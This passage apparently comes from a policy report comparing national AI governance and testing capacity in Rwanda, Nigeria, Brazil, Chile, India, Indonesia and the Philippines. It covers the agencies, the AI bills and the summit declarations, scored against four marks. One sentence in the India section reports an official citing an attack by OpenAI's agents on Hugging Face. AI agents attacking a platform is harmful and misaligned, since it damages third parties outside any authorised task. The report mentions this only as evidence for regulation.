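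The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy* (2023) makes 14 recommendations, mostly on skills, computing, data and AI adoption. It proposes a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate the plan, monitor progress and represent Rwanda abroad. The only item resembling public testing is a plan for the regulator, RURA, to start "regulatory sandbox" projects, where developers could build or evaluate AI products in line with its ethical guidelines.

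Rwanda planned a sandbox for testing AI before governments called for public capability in any summit text. It is much less clear that the sandbox exists. RURA still has time, since the plan runs to the 2027/28 financial year, but no results from an AI sandbox have been published.

The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported in May 2023 that the policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, of which the government and its partners had funded or budgeted at least $1.2 million, or less than 2 per cent. In June 2024 an official told the newspaper that the ministry had set up an AI office to ensure that institutions introduced the technology responsibly. The office probably opened after Bletchley, but the ministry was carrying out a recommendation that the cabinet had approved earlier.

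### The Kigali summit

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. President Paul Kagame addressed it on 3 April, according to KT Press' *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (2026). Delegates signed the Africa Declaration on AI, which Buza and Taha summarise as a commitment to responsible national policies in line with the African Union's strategy, to better data governance, and to an Africa AI Council and an Africa AI Fund. A headline in ITEdgeNews' *Rwanda creates National Artificial Intelligence Agency to accelerate AI adoption* put the fund at $60 billion, far more than Rwanda had found for its own policy. It is unclear how much of that anyone has paid in.

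Buza and Taha's one-sentence summary of the declaration doesn't mention evaluations or safety institutes, though the full text may. The main promises are about data, money and a council, which suggests that African governments chose different priorities from the Bletchley hosts when they controlled the agenda.

### An agency to speed up AI

On 8 June 2026 Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, the country's first public institution devoted entirely to AI. iAfrica reported that it takes over the work of the ministry's AI office. Its mandate covers government services, research, skills, industry, commercialisation, international partnerships, and "ethics and safety".

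Ingabire explained the decision in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She called the agency "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development" and listed five problems it should solve: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment. Safety was not on the list. Her main argument for acting now was that countries are competing for infrastructure and talent. Neither Bletchley nor any other summit comes up in the interview.

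She also said that the agency would not replace the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which keeps its work on policy, governance and "regulatory experimentation". The UN Development Programme's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) credits the centre with helping Rwanda to design and test policy frameworks, which is a different skill from testing models. The assessment also found that computing is expensive in Rwanda and that few people there have advanced AI skills, so a Rwandan testing team would have trouble hiring.

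On 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officials, for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The head of operations came from the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme that puts AI into health care, schools and farming. The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* reports that partners including the Gates Foundation have put about Rwf25 billion (roughly $17 million) into the hub. This money is separate from the agency's own budget, which no report gives.

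Moses Mugisha, who leads a Rwandan law students' association, argues in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that Rwanda was right to train people before writing rules, because a regulator who can't interpret a risk assessment can't enforce anything. This is a reasonable version of the view that institutions take time. But Mugisha also thinks the next step is due. Rwanda has no binding AI law, and the agency's power to make companies comply is unclear. Dealers already import cars with self-driving hardware that nobody has certified for Rwandan roads, and the law doesn't settle who would be liable if a driver switched it on.

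### How the two countries score

| Body | Mandate to test AI | Budget for testing | Technical staff | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAIR (Nigeria, 2020) | Research, training and governance, no known testing duty | None reported | Likely, but none known to test AI | None found |
| National AI Trust (Nigeria, 2025) | Oversight in general | None reported | None reported | None found |
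| Nigeria's data protection commission | Only where AI uses personal data | None reported | None reported | Impact assessments of nine companies, no model tests |
| RURA (Rwanda) | Planned sandboxes | None reported | None reported | None found |
| National AI Agency (Rwanda, 2026) | "Ethics and safety", testing not mentioned | None reported | Three senior managers | None found |

No body in either country clearly earns any of the marks. Rwanda's agency comes closest to the first, because a cabinet decision created it and its work includes safety. It would earn that mark if its founding law or internal rules made it responsible for testing. Nigeria's NCAIR is probably closest to the third, since it has worked on a real AI product.

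As in Kenya, a small team or budget line could have gone unreported. The available accounts don't break down NCAIR's spending, and the Rwandan agency is too new to have a record.

### The signature as a result of the policy

Rwanda's agency and most of Nigeria's plans came after November 2023, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the summit caused them. Interest in AI grew everywhere in those years, and both governments had already decided to build an AI sector. The word "safety" in the Rwandan agency's mandate may not have come from Bletchley either, because Rwanda's 2023 policy had already called for "ethical and safety precautions".

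Rwanda's signature looks more like a product of its AI policy than a cause of it. One of the policy's 14 recommendations was to help shape AI principles in international forums, and the ministry planned to measure success partly by how many such forums Rwanda had joined as an active member. Six months later, Ingabire was at Bletchley, where endorsing the declaration was an easy way to do what the cabinet had already approved.

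Some influence is more plausible in Nigeria, whose officials wrote their strategy after signing the declaration and cited it in the text. That influence would most likely appear in the risk framework, but UNESCO's recommendation and the American framework, both older than Bletchley, could equally have inspired it. Showing that signing mattered would require a duty, post or budget line that officials justified by citing the declaration. Neither government's published record contains one so far.

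## Brazil and Chile: AI bills and who would enforce them

Brazil and Chile have taken a different route to public oversight of AI by proposing general AI laws. In each country, a bill would sort AI systems by risk and let regulators audit the riskier ones. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. If they pass, both countries will have public bodies with stronger legal powers than a typical safety institute, but these bodies might never test a model.

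### A bill older than Bletchley

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. A commission of jurists had drafted it after studying earlier Brazilian proposals and other countries' laws. The law firm Campos Thomaz, in *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), described the bill as largely inspired by European legislation.

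Under that first version, developers would classify their own systems. Systems with "excessive" risk would be illegal. A developer could sell a high-risk system after meeting certain requirements, such as assessing its likely effects and testing its robustness. The bill therefore included testing from the start, but assigned it to companies.

The Senate's interest in AI goes back further still. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists two bills from 2019, one from 2020 and one from 2021 among the bills the Senate shelved when it passed Bill 2338. The transcript in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) shows that a temporary committee was already studying the jurists' report on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. The committee was supposed to finish within 120 days but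 took more than a year. It received almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll call, and four senators recorded their opposition. The approved text still sorts AI systems by risk, based on how they affect people's lives and fundamental rights.

### Waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

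The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a 33-member special committee, which he announced in *Ato da Presidência* (2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

The Chamber had still not voted by June 2026. Motta ruled out a vote that week because the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. That is sensible, since any bill the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate.

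In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the year's elections. On 1 October the deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada no Brasil* (2026). There is no sign of a vote since.

While the general law was stalled, companies still had to adapt to strict, immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). This is decent evidence that safety institutes are the wrong measure, because an existing institution used its ordinary powers on an AI problem that Brazilians care about.

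### A data protection agency in charge

In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a second bill, No. 6237/2025, as Baumert (2025) reported in *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*. It would create the national system of AI governance that the senators had put in their own bill. The constitution reserves bills that reorganise the executive for the president, which is probably why the government wrote its own version. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a referral within Brazil's lawyers' institute, reproduces the text and notes that it changes the Senate's provisions. The system would have four main parts:

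- a council made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the data protection agency, ANPD, which would set policy,
- ANPD itself, which would write general rules and regulate any activity that has no regulator of its own,
- the existing sector regulators, which would supervise AI in their own fields,
- two advisory committees, one for civil society and business and one for independent scientists.

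In the explanatory memorandum, ministers stress that the bill gives new duties to existing sector regulators and creates no new regulators. This is close to what Acharya calls localization. Some of the council's duties also clearly reflect local concerns, such as writing guidelines to protect workers whose jobs AI might replace.

ANPD wanted this role. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on a draft of the Senate bill, the agency described its part in regulating AI as predominant, arguing that data protection applies across the public and private sectors. Sharing the work with sector regulators could still lead to conflicts. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) proposes a joint rule-making agenda and a way to settle disputes between regulators, presumably because the organization expects them.

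The agency is also young and busy. Its first board took office in late 2020, and in September 2025 it became responsible for enforcing a new law on protecting children online. A presidential decree made it a full regulatory agency in 2025, and Congress made the change permanent by law in February 2026 (ANPD, 2026). Brownpipe's *ANPD balanço de 5 anos*, a weak source because it is a company blog, says the agency plans to double its workforce and hire more than 200 permanent specialists. Even if that is right, the new staff would have to cover data protection and children's safety as well as AI, and nothing suggests they would test models.

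Article 3 contains the clearest reference to public testing in the government's bill. It would allow federal bodies that fund innovation to support infrastructure for assessing the safety and transparency of AI models. This resembles the part of the Bletchley agenda about safety-testing tools, but the support is optional, and the article names no specific body and provides no money. A budget line for this purpose in Brazil's national AI plan would be much better evidence that the government intends to provide the support.

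### Who would test a chatbot in Portuguese?

Suppose an American company releases a general-purpose chatbot in Brazil, and people ask it in Portuguese about medicines, debts and how to vote. Under current law, ANPD could look into how the company handles personal data, but no public body is specifically responsible for finding out how the chatbot behaves.

If Congress passed the government's bill in its current form, ANPD would have most of the responsibility for regulating the chatbot, because no sector regulator covers chatbots in general. The agency could use several powers.

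| Power | Would it apply to the chatbot? | What ANPD would get |
|---|---|---|
| Audit an application, or order an audit | Only if the application is high-risk or has significant legal effects | Information from the company, which ANPD must keep confidential |
| Designate a general-purpose model as "materially relevant" | Yes | A label, with no test attached to it in this bill |
| Open a procedure to decide how risky an application is | Yes, after a reasoned request | Possibly a new classification, which could allow an audit |
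| Order an algorithmic impact assessment | Probably, if ANPD gives reasons | An assessment, not necessarily a test |
| Investigate jointly with a sector regulator | Yes, on well-founded suspicion of a breach | Not specified |
| Accredit outside institutions for audits and research | Possibly | Access to data for those institutions |

The audit power is the most useful one, but it is poorly suited to the chatbot. ANPD would probably have to classify the chatbot as high-risk before auditing it, and a product that helps people with recipes and homework is probably not high-risk. Classification could also take months, and by then the company might well have replaced the model. A bank's lending tool built on the same model probably would be high-risk, but the banking regulator would audit it, and the underlying model might get little attention.

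None of these powers clearly gives ANPD access to a model before its release, when testing is most useful. Cade, the competition authority, would have the most explicit right of access and could order developers of high-risk systems to open their training, validation and test data. It could do so only when investigating concrete signs of anti-competitive conduct, so it couldn't demand the data just because a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

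All of this matters less for a basic test, because anyone can open an account. Two ANPD officials who know Portuguese and a little programming could ask the chatbot a few hundred questions, score the answers and publish them. The small Swahili test described earlier needed only a consumer computer. The agency mainly lacks staff assigned to this kind of work. Legal powers become important for harder questions, such as how the model behaves without its safeguards or how often it has already caused harm.

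### A regulator with audit powers is not a testing institute

ANPD would earn the first of the four marks if the government's bill passed, because its legal mandate would include auditing AI systems. Kenya's proposed AI Commissioner would have earned it the same way. ANPD already has a budget and staff, but the marks for these require money and engineers for testing, and there is no public sign of either. The fourth mark, published evaluations, would be the hardest to earn. ANPD would have to publish annual reports on its activities, but its duty to keep audit information confidential would discourage it from publishing detailed results on particular products.

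It is partly unfair to judge a regulator by the standards of a laboratory in this way, since a regulator mainly checks whether a company has broken a rule, whereas a testing institute studies what a model does. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a medicine in Portuguese even if its developer had filed every required document. A regulator would also be right to act against a developer that never filed the required assessment, even if its chatbot answered safely.

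A regulator can also demand documents, order changes and fine a company that refuses, which most institutes can't do. An institute without legal powers depends on developers to voluntarily give it more access than the public has. If it finds a serious problem, it can only publish the result or tell someone with more power. A regulator is more useful to a Brazilian who has been wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software.

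But a regulator that can't test AI systems depends on what companies tell it, or on hired auditors whose work it can't check well. So Brazil still needs somebody who can run evaluations, even if enforcement matters more than research. This doesn't require a separate institute. A small unit inside ANPD would be enough, or perhaps a university laboratory that ANPD accredits and pays. Either could meet all four marks. The government's bill allows both options but doesn't require either one, which is its main weakness as a safety measure.

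### Chile's bill and a change of government

Chile's general AI bill entered Congress in 2023 and has reached the Senate. It sorts AI systems into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the bill would prohibit "social scoring", manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, identifying people in real time in public spaces by their faces or other biometric data. AI systems used in education, employment, health and policing would face strict limits.

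Under Chile's bill, a supervisor would check compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (a Chilean tax unit), or roughly $1.5 million. That is far more than the maximum fixed fine in Kenya's bill. CNN Chile's account does not name the supervisor. Chile's planned data protection agency would be an obvious candidate, given Brazil's choice, but it may not be ready for extra work. *Protección de datos personales* (Senado de Chile, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Senate committee backed a bill to delay the new data protection law until December 2027, partly to give the agency time to write its rules.

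The chatbot example would raise the same problem in Chile as in Brazil, because the reported audit power covers high-risk systems. The Chilean bill applies to providers, importers and distributors, but CNN Chile describes the foreign ones it covers as those domiciled in Chile. If so, a developer with no legal presence there might fall outside the bill, and the supervisor would have to pursue whichever local firm distributed the chatbot.

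In August, the government of Chile's president, José Antonio Kast, was preparing to replace the whole text of the AI bill it inherited from Gabriel Boric's administration. Science minister Ximena Lincolao called the bill "incongruous" and too focused on preventing risks and prohibiting things, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley sobre Inteligencia Artificial de Boric* (2026). Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected, as Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley de IA*.

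By early November, Lincolao's draft faced technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress, according to Cooperativa.cl's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The fiscal objection was to a tax break that would let technology firms write off their investments at once. The article reports no objection that the draft did too little to test AI systems.

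The Senate's science committee eventually stopped waiting and unanimously approved the old bill in principle. It sent the bill to the full Senate, with a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The science ministry was expected to present its own text by then, but it is unclear whether it did. The supervisor with audit powers could therefore still be removed from the bill.

A narrower proposal on deepfakes has advanced more easily. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle in July 2026 with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA y combate los deepfakes* (2026). It would recognise a "right to digital integrity" and put duties on platforms and people who create content. Chilean politicians can evidently agree on AI rules when the harm is familiar, roughly as the writers who want governments to start with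 local harms would expect.

### European law or the summits?

In both countries, European law has had more influence than the summits. Chile's Senate describes its bill as inspired by the EU AI Act, and Lincolao criticises the bill for following European legislation. Brazil's jurists finished their draft before the Bletchley summit. The contents of the bills also resemble European law more than the summit texts, which mention risk-based policies in general terms but contain no list of banned uses, high-risk category or fines.

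The citations in Brazil's official papers are less helpful. In the memorandum to the government's bill, ministers mention only Bill 2338, and cite no summit declaration or foreign law. The omission of Bletchley is weak evidence that the declaration had no effect, because ministers also left out the EU, whose influence on Bill 2338 is fairly clear.

The summits might still have affected what senators added to Bill 2338 during 2024, or the power in the government's bill to designate important general-purpose models. The EU is the likelier source of that power too, because its AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Senators also heard other foreign views at a September 2024 hearing on self-regulation, where two of the five speakers came from policy groups in Washington, one of them a trade association for technology companies.

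Brazil's legislative progress doesn't match its record of endorsements either. Brazil did not endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, yet its Senate passed the AI bill less than seven months later. If the summit texts had been prompting the legislation, the Senate would probably have hesitated after that.

Chile's government may soon turn from the European model to those of the United States and Singapore. T13 reports that Lincolao's proposal draws on both countries' experience because they encourage investment and innovation. Singapore is an odd example to follow if the government wants only lighter rules, because its safety institute helped lead the Network's joint tests. Copying Singapore fully would give Chile a public body that tests AI models, which the European-style bill does not clearly provide for.

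## India's AI safety institute, compared with Indonesia and the Philippines

Of the eight governments, only India's has announced an AI safety institute and included it in a funded programme. It announced the institute in January 2025, and the programme now includes thirteen research projects on safe AI. In October 2026, however, a senior official described the institute's "formal constitution" as still to come. Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed the same Bletchley and Seoul texts as India but have not announced institutes, so the texts alone probably don't explain why India went further.

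### An announcement eleven days before Paris

In September 2024, after talking to people in industry and government, Chaudhuri (2024) outlined a possible Indian AI safety institute in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. By 20 December, the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model, according to a written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.

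In early January the government's AI unit, IndiaAI, signed an agreement with Microsoft. It was largely about training 500,000 people, but the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence's potential* (2025) also lists support for setting up a safety institute. It is unclear what support Microsoft promised, which matters because the institute might one day have to test Microsoft's products.

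Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister of electronics and IT, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit that India co-chaired. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) recorded a promise of a "techno-legal approach", meaning technical tools alongside laws. The ministry wanted the institute to help researchers and developers build tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety. This work is useful, but it isn't the same as testing models. Vaishnaw and other officials made several other announcements that day, including access to more than 18,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models.

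IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the institute as part of the "Safe and Trusted" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The institute follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take up separate projects. These projects are supposed to use Indian datasets and take account of the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity.

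This design is sensible for a country with many good engineering schools. The government doesn't have to compete with technology companies for a hundred full-time researchers, and a team that already works on Tamil or Bengali can start at once. But each university team is responsible only for its own project. When millions of Indians start using a new chatbot, a central hub has to decide to test it that month, find people to do the work, and publish the result. India does not seem to have built that hub.

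### Thirteen projects

IndiaAI chose eight projects in the first round. One, at the engineering university IIT Jodhpur, is on "machine unlearning", or making a trained model forget particular data. Others deal with explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms. The second round covered watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October that IndiaAI had selected five of more than 400 proposals.

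A year later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said it had thirteen projects and planned to add more once the institute was formally set up, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Thirteen is the sum of the earlier eight and five, so the programme had apparently not grown in that year.

The dates also make it hard to credit the institute with any of this research. IndiaAI had selected the first eight projects by December 2024 and opened the second round on 10 December, seven weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The thirteen projects would very likely exist without the institute, which so far looks like a new name for a grant programme that was already running.

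Indian newspapers disagree about whether the institute exists. In late September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described it as established and working on testing, standards and evaluation. Eight days later, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Shrivastava is better placed to know than either newspaper, and his remark about a future "formal constitution" suggests that the opinion piece was closer to the truth.

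The Mission's safety pillar has little money. The Mission as a whole has ₹10,372 crore for five years, a little over $1 billion (a crore is ten million). According to veda.ng, a website that analysed a February 2026 ministry reply to parliament, 1 per cent of this is for overheads, and the safety pillar gets about a fifth as much as overheads, or about ₹20 crore (roughly $2 million). If the thirteen projects shared all of it equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, less than $200,000, and nothing would remain for a hub. The safety figures are estimates, since the ministry's reply does not break down actual spending by pillar and no sum for an individual project was found.

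The Mission as a whole has struggled to spend its budget. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its spending estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. The difference is more than fifty times the safety pillar's five-year allocation, which is small because officials chose to make it so rather than because the programme ran out of money.

No published account names a director or any employee of the institute. The researchers on the thirteen projects have technical skills, and some could presumably evaluate a model, but they work for their own organisations.

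The institute has published no evaluations under its own name either. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". That may be a little harsh. In August, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks launched a platform for testing AI systems under Indian conditions. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) says the platform covers safety, dialects and Indian legal reasoning, among other things. A spoke of the institute should be doing this sort of work. Rediff's report does not mention the institute, though, so for now the platform is evidence of Indian universities' abilities rather than of anything the government has built.

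### Guidelines and a late consultation paper

The ministry, known as MeitY, published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025 and gave the institute its own section, after one on a new AI Governance Group. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau released an official explainer that adds a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and presents all three bodies as part of a "whole-of-government model". The guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and sector regulators, as Brazil's government proposes to do.

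Guidelines can't give an institute legal powers, so if India's institute found that a lending tool treated lower-caste applicants unfairly, it would have to persuade the bank regulator to act. The British institute also started without legal powers, but it had money and staff.

Business Standard interviewed two people from the industry who disagreed about regulation. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator that could demand tests and delay the release of an unsafe model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thought binding rules should apply only to uses such as hiring, credit and insurance, since India mostly deploys models that others have built. But both thought India needed independent testing. Padmanabhuni wanted testers to check how models handle regional accents, caste and religion, which few foreign institutes are likely to do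 well.

Firmer rules may soon replace the guidelines. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Safety was to be its most important subject, although he also said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility". The paper would be a natural place to propose a legal mandate for the institute. The ministry had not released the paper by 6 December and blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

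The ministry does run other technical tests. Its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in July that India was testing critical computer systems with the AI models available to it. *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Krishnan was also negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. These tests use AI to examine India's own infrastructure, so they don't count as evaluations of AI. But they show that the ministry can find engineers quickly when it considers a problem urgent.

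### The reasons officials gave

Officials have explained the institute in several ways, and the published accounts of their remarks don't mention Bletchley. In December 2024 they cited a general need for "guardrails". The following month they cited "AI risks & Safety Challenges", with a strong emphasis on Indian data and conditions. On 17 February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about deepfakes and threats to vulnerable groups, and listed the institute among India's responses, along with watermarks and data protection. Lokmat Times published the news agency ANI's report as *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026).

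This looks like localization as Acharya describes it. The government took the name and general idea of a safety institute from abroad, dropped most of the material about weapons and loss of control, and attached the rest to a research programme it already had. Deepfakes are a problem in India, and the government has acted on them through ordinary regulation. In February 2026 it amended its IT rules to require platforms to take down AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. Someone who thinks institutes are the wrong measure could fairly argue that this rule has been more useful than the institute.

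By October the officials' worries had moved closer to those in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence of a "dire need" for regulation. Events in 2026 evidently made frontier risks more concrete for the Indian government than the declaration had.

The summits may still have mattered indirectly. It is hard to believe that India would have chosen the name "AI Safety Institute" if the UK and the US had not launched theirs around the Bletchley summit. The ministry also announced the institute just before the Paris summit, which suggests that it wanted something to show there. As in Kenya's case, though, neither the name nor the timing would have required India to sign a declaration.

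### A declaration without the word "safety"

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as moving from safety to impact. The summit's declaration supports this description, since its full text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the word "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

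Ninety countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture endorsed the declaration. The countries include China, Russia, and the US and the UK, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Of the eight governments considered here, only Nigeria did not endorse it, and there is no public explanation for its absence.

In a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsing governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, and policies that "enable innovation". They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. A small country could benefit from this, since good benchmarks take a long time to write, but it would still need someone to run them. The text does not mention safety institutes or government testing. It does mention an international network of institutions,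 but for using AI in scientific research.

Companies made separate voluntary commitments, which the Indian government announced as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts them among the summit's few tangible results, but they don't require any government to set up an institution.

As host, India had more influence over this text than over any of the earlier ones. It could have asked for a sentence encouraging governments to create testing bodies and offered its own institute as a model for poorer countries. Either India didn't try or other governments objected. It seems more likely that India didn't try, because an institute is harder to promote without a director and some results.

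India hasn't joined the Network either, although NIST noted that the Network's discussions would continue at the New Delhi summit. UK AISI's 2026 list has the same ten members as in November 2024, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines are not among them. Kenya is a member despite having no institute, and India, which has announced one, could surely have met the Network's loose entry rule. The public record doesn't show whether India declined an invitation or never received one.

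### Indonesia's unsigned regulation

Indonesia has had a national AI strategy since 2020 and an ethics guideline since 2023. The Ministry of Communication and Digital (Komdigi) now leads work on a roadmap to carry out the strategy. The OECD's entry for the *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) lists priorities including ethics and governance, talent, infrastructure and data, research and innovation, and investment. The entry does not mention a testing body.

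The white paper has no legal force, so the government wants to issue the roadmap as a presidential regulation. It missed its original target of 2025 and promised the regulation for early 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). On 27 July 2026 the ministry announced that drafting was complete, and a day later its deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said the text had passed a review by other ministries and was awaiting the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). Patria wants a dedicated AI law to follow. There is no sign that President Prabowo Subianto had signed the regulation by early December.

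Komdigi originally worked on two drafts, one for the roadmap and one on safety and security in the use of AI, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*. By July officials were describing the second as being about ethics. Translation could explain the change, or the ministry may have narrowed what it wanted to regulate.

The draft mainly aims to get the government to use AI. It sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt the technology from 2026 to 2029, "especially in the president's priority programs" (quoted in Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). One of those programmes is a $15 billion free-meals scheme. If officials let an AI system decide which schools get food first, or flag suppliers for fraud, they would have good reason to test it for errors, and the cost of testing would be trivial compared with the scheme's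 budget. None of the reports on the draft mentions a body to do this testing.

However, the regulation could give some office a role in testing, since Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026) files it under design and testing standards and under the governance of an AI authority. The final text would show whether it does. The new agency that officials have described is for personal data. According to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026), it would have its own structure and report to the president through Komdigi. In July, Patria expected to finish the regulation for it within two months. Such an agency might take on AI later, as Brazil's data protection agency wants to.

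### The Philippines has nearly fifty bills

Unlike Indonesia's government, the Philippine Congress has to choose among many AI bodies its members have proposed. Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) reported about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate. The main proposals for a new authority differ in who would control it and what it would do.

| Proposed body | Bill | What it would do |
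|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission | Senate Bill 25 | Certify and monitor AI risks |
| Philippine Council on AI, with an AI Board and a research centre | House Bill 13 | The council would guide policy under the ICT department, and the board would regulate |
| Bureau of AI Systems | House Bill 57 | Sit inside the ICT department as part of a general AI code |
| AI Development Authority | House Bill 9582 | Sit under the science department, with stricter rules for high-risk systems |

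Senate Bill 25 comes closest to Bletchley's concerns. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25) including authorisation of goods or services* (2025) notes that the bill covers artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which the reports on the Kenyan, Brazilian and Chilean bills do not mention. The bill also requires authorisation, and the commission, like Brazil's regulator, would need its own testers to handle this well.

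The council has the most bills behind it. MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a repost of a March explainer, lists one Senate bill and five House bills that would create it. The Philippine House of Representatives' *HB 00013* would have the council evaluate the impact of AI systems, which sounds more like policy analysis than laboratory work. The House's *House Bill No. 57* proposes the bureau, and Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the proposed authority under the science department.

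A House working group is trying to combine several of these bills into one. It held its second meeting on the substitute bill on 13 July 2026, where researchers from the University of the Philippines presented the views of 138 people from government, business, universities and civil society, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026). No report since then shows either chamber passing a bill. Even if the House passed one soon, it would still have to agree on a department with the Senate, which would have its own preferences.

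Outside Congress, a National AI Center for Research and Innovation launched on 26 February 2026. Its name suggests it will develop and promote AI, like Nigeria's national centre. It may employ people who could test models, but there are no reports that they have been asked to do so.

### Why India got further

None of the bodies in the three countries earns a mark outright.

| Body | Mandate to test AI | Budget for testing | Technical staff | Published evaluations |
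|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced, but not formally constituted in October 2026 | None reported for the institute, about ₹20 crore for the safety pillar | Researchers on 13 projects, no known staff of its own | None found |
| Komdigi (Indonesia) | Leads AI policy, no known testing duty | None reported | None reported | None found |
| Data protection agency (Indonesia) | Planned, for personal data | None reported | None reported | None found |
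| AI authority (Philippines) | Rival bills, none passed | No | No | No |
| National AI Center for Research and Innovation (Philippines) | No known testing duty | None reported | None reported | None found |

India is still ahead of Indonesia and the Philippines because it has set aside money for AI safety research and selected people to do it. It is perhaps halfway to earning the mark for budget and staff. The Philippines could overtake India on the mandate if the Philippine Congress passed a strong bill.

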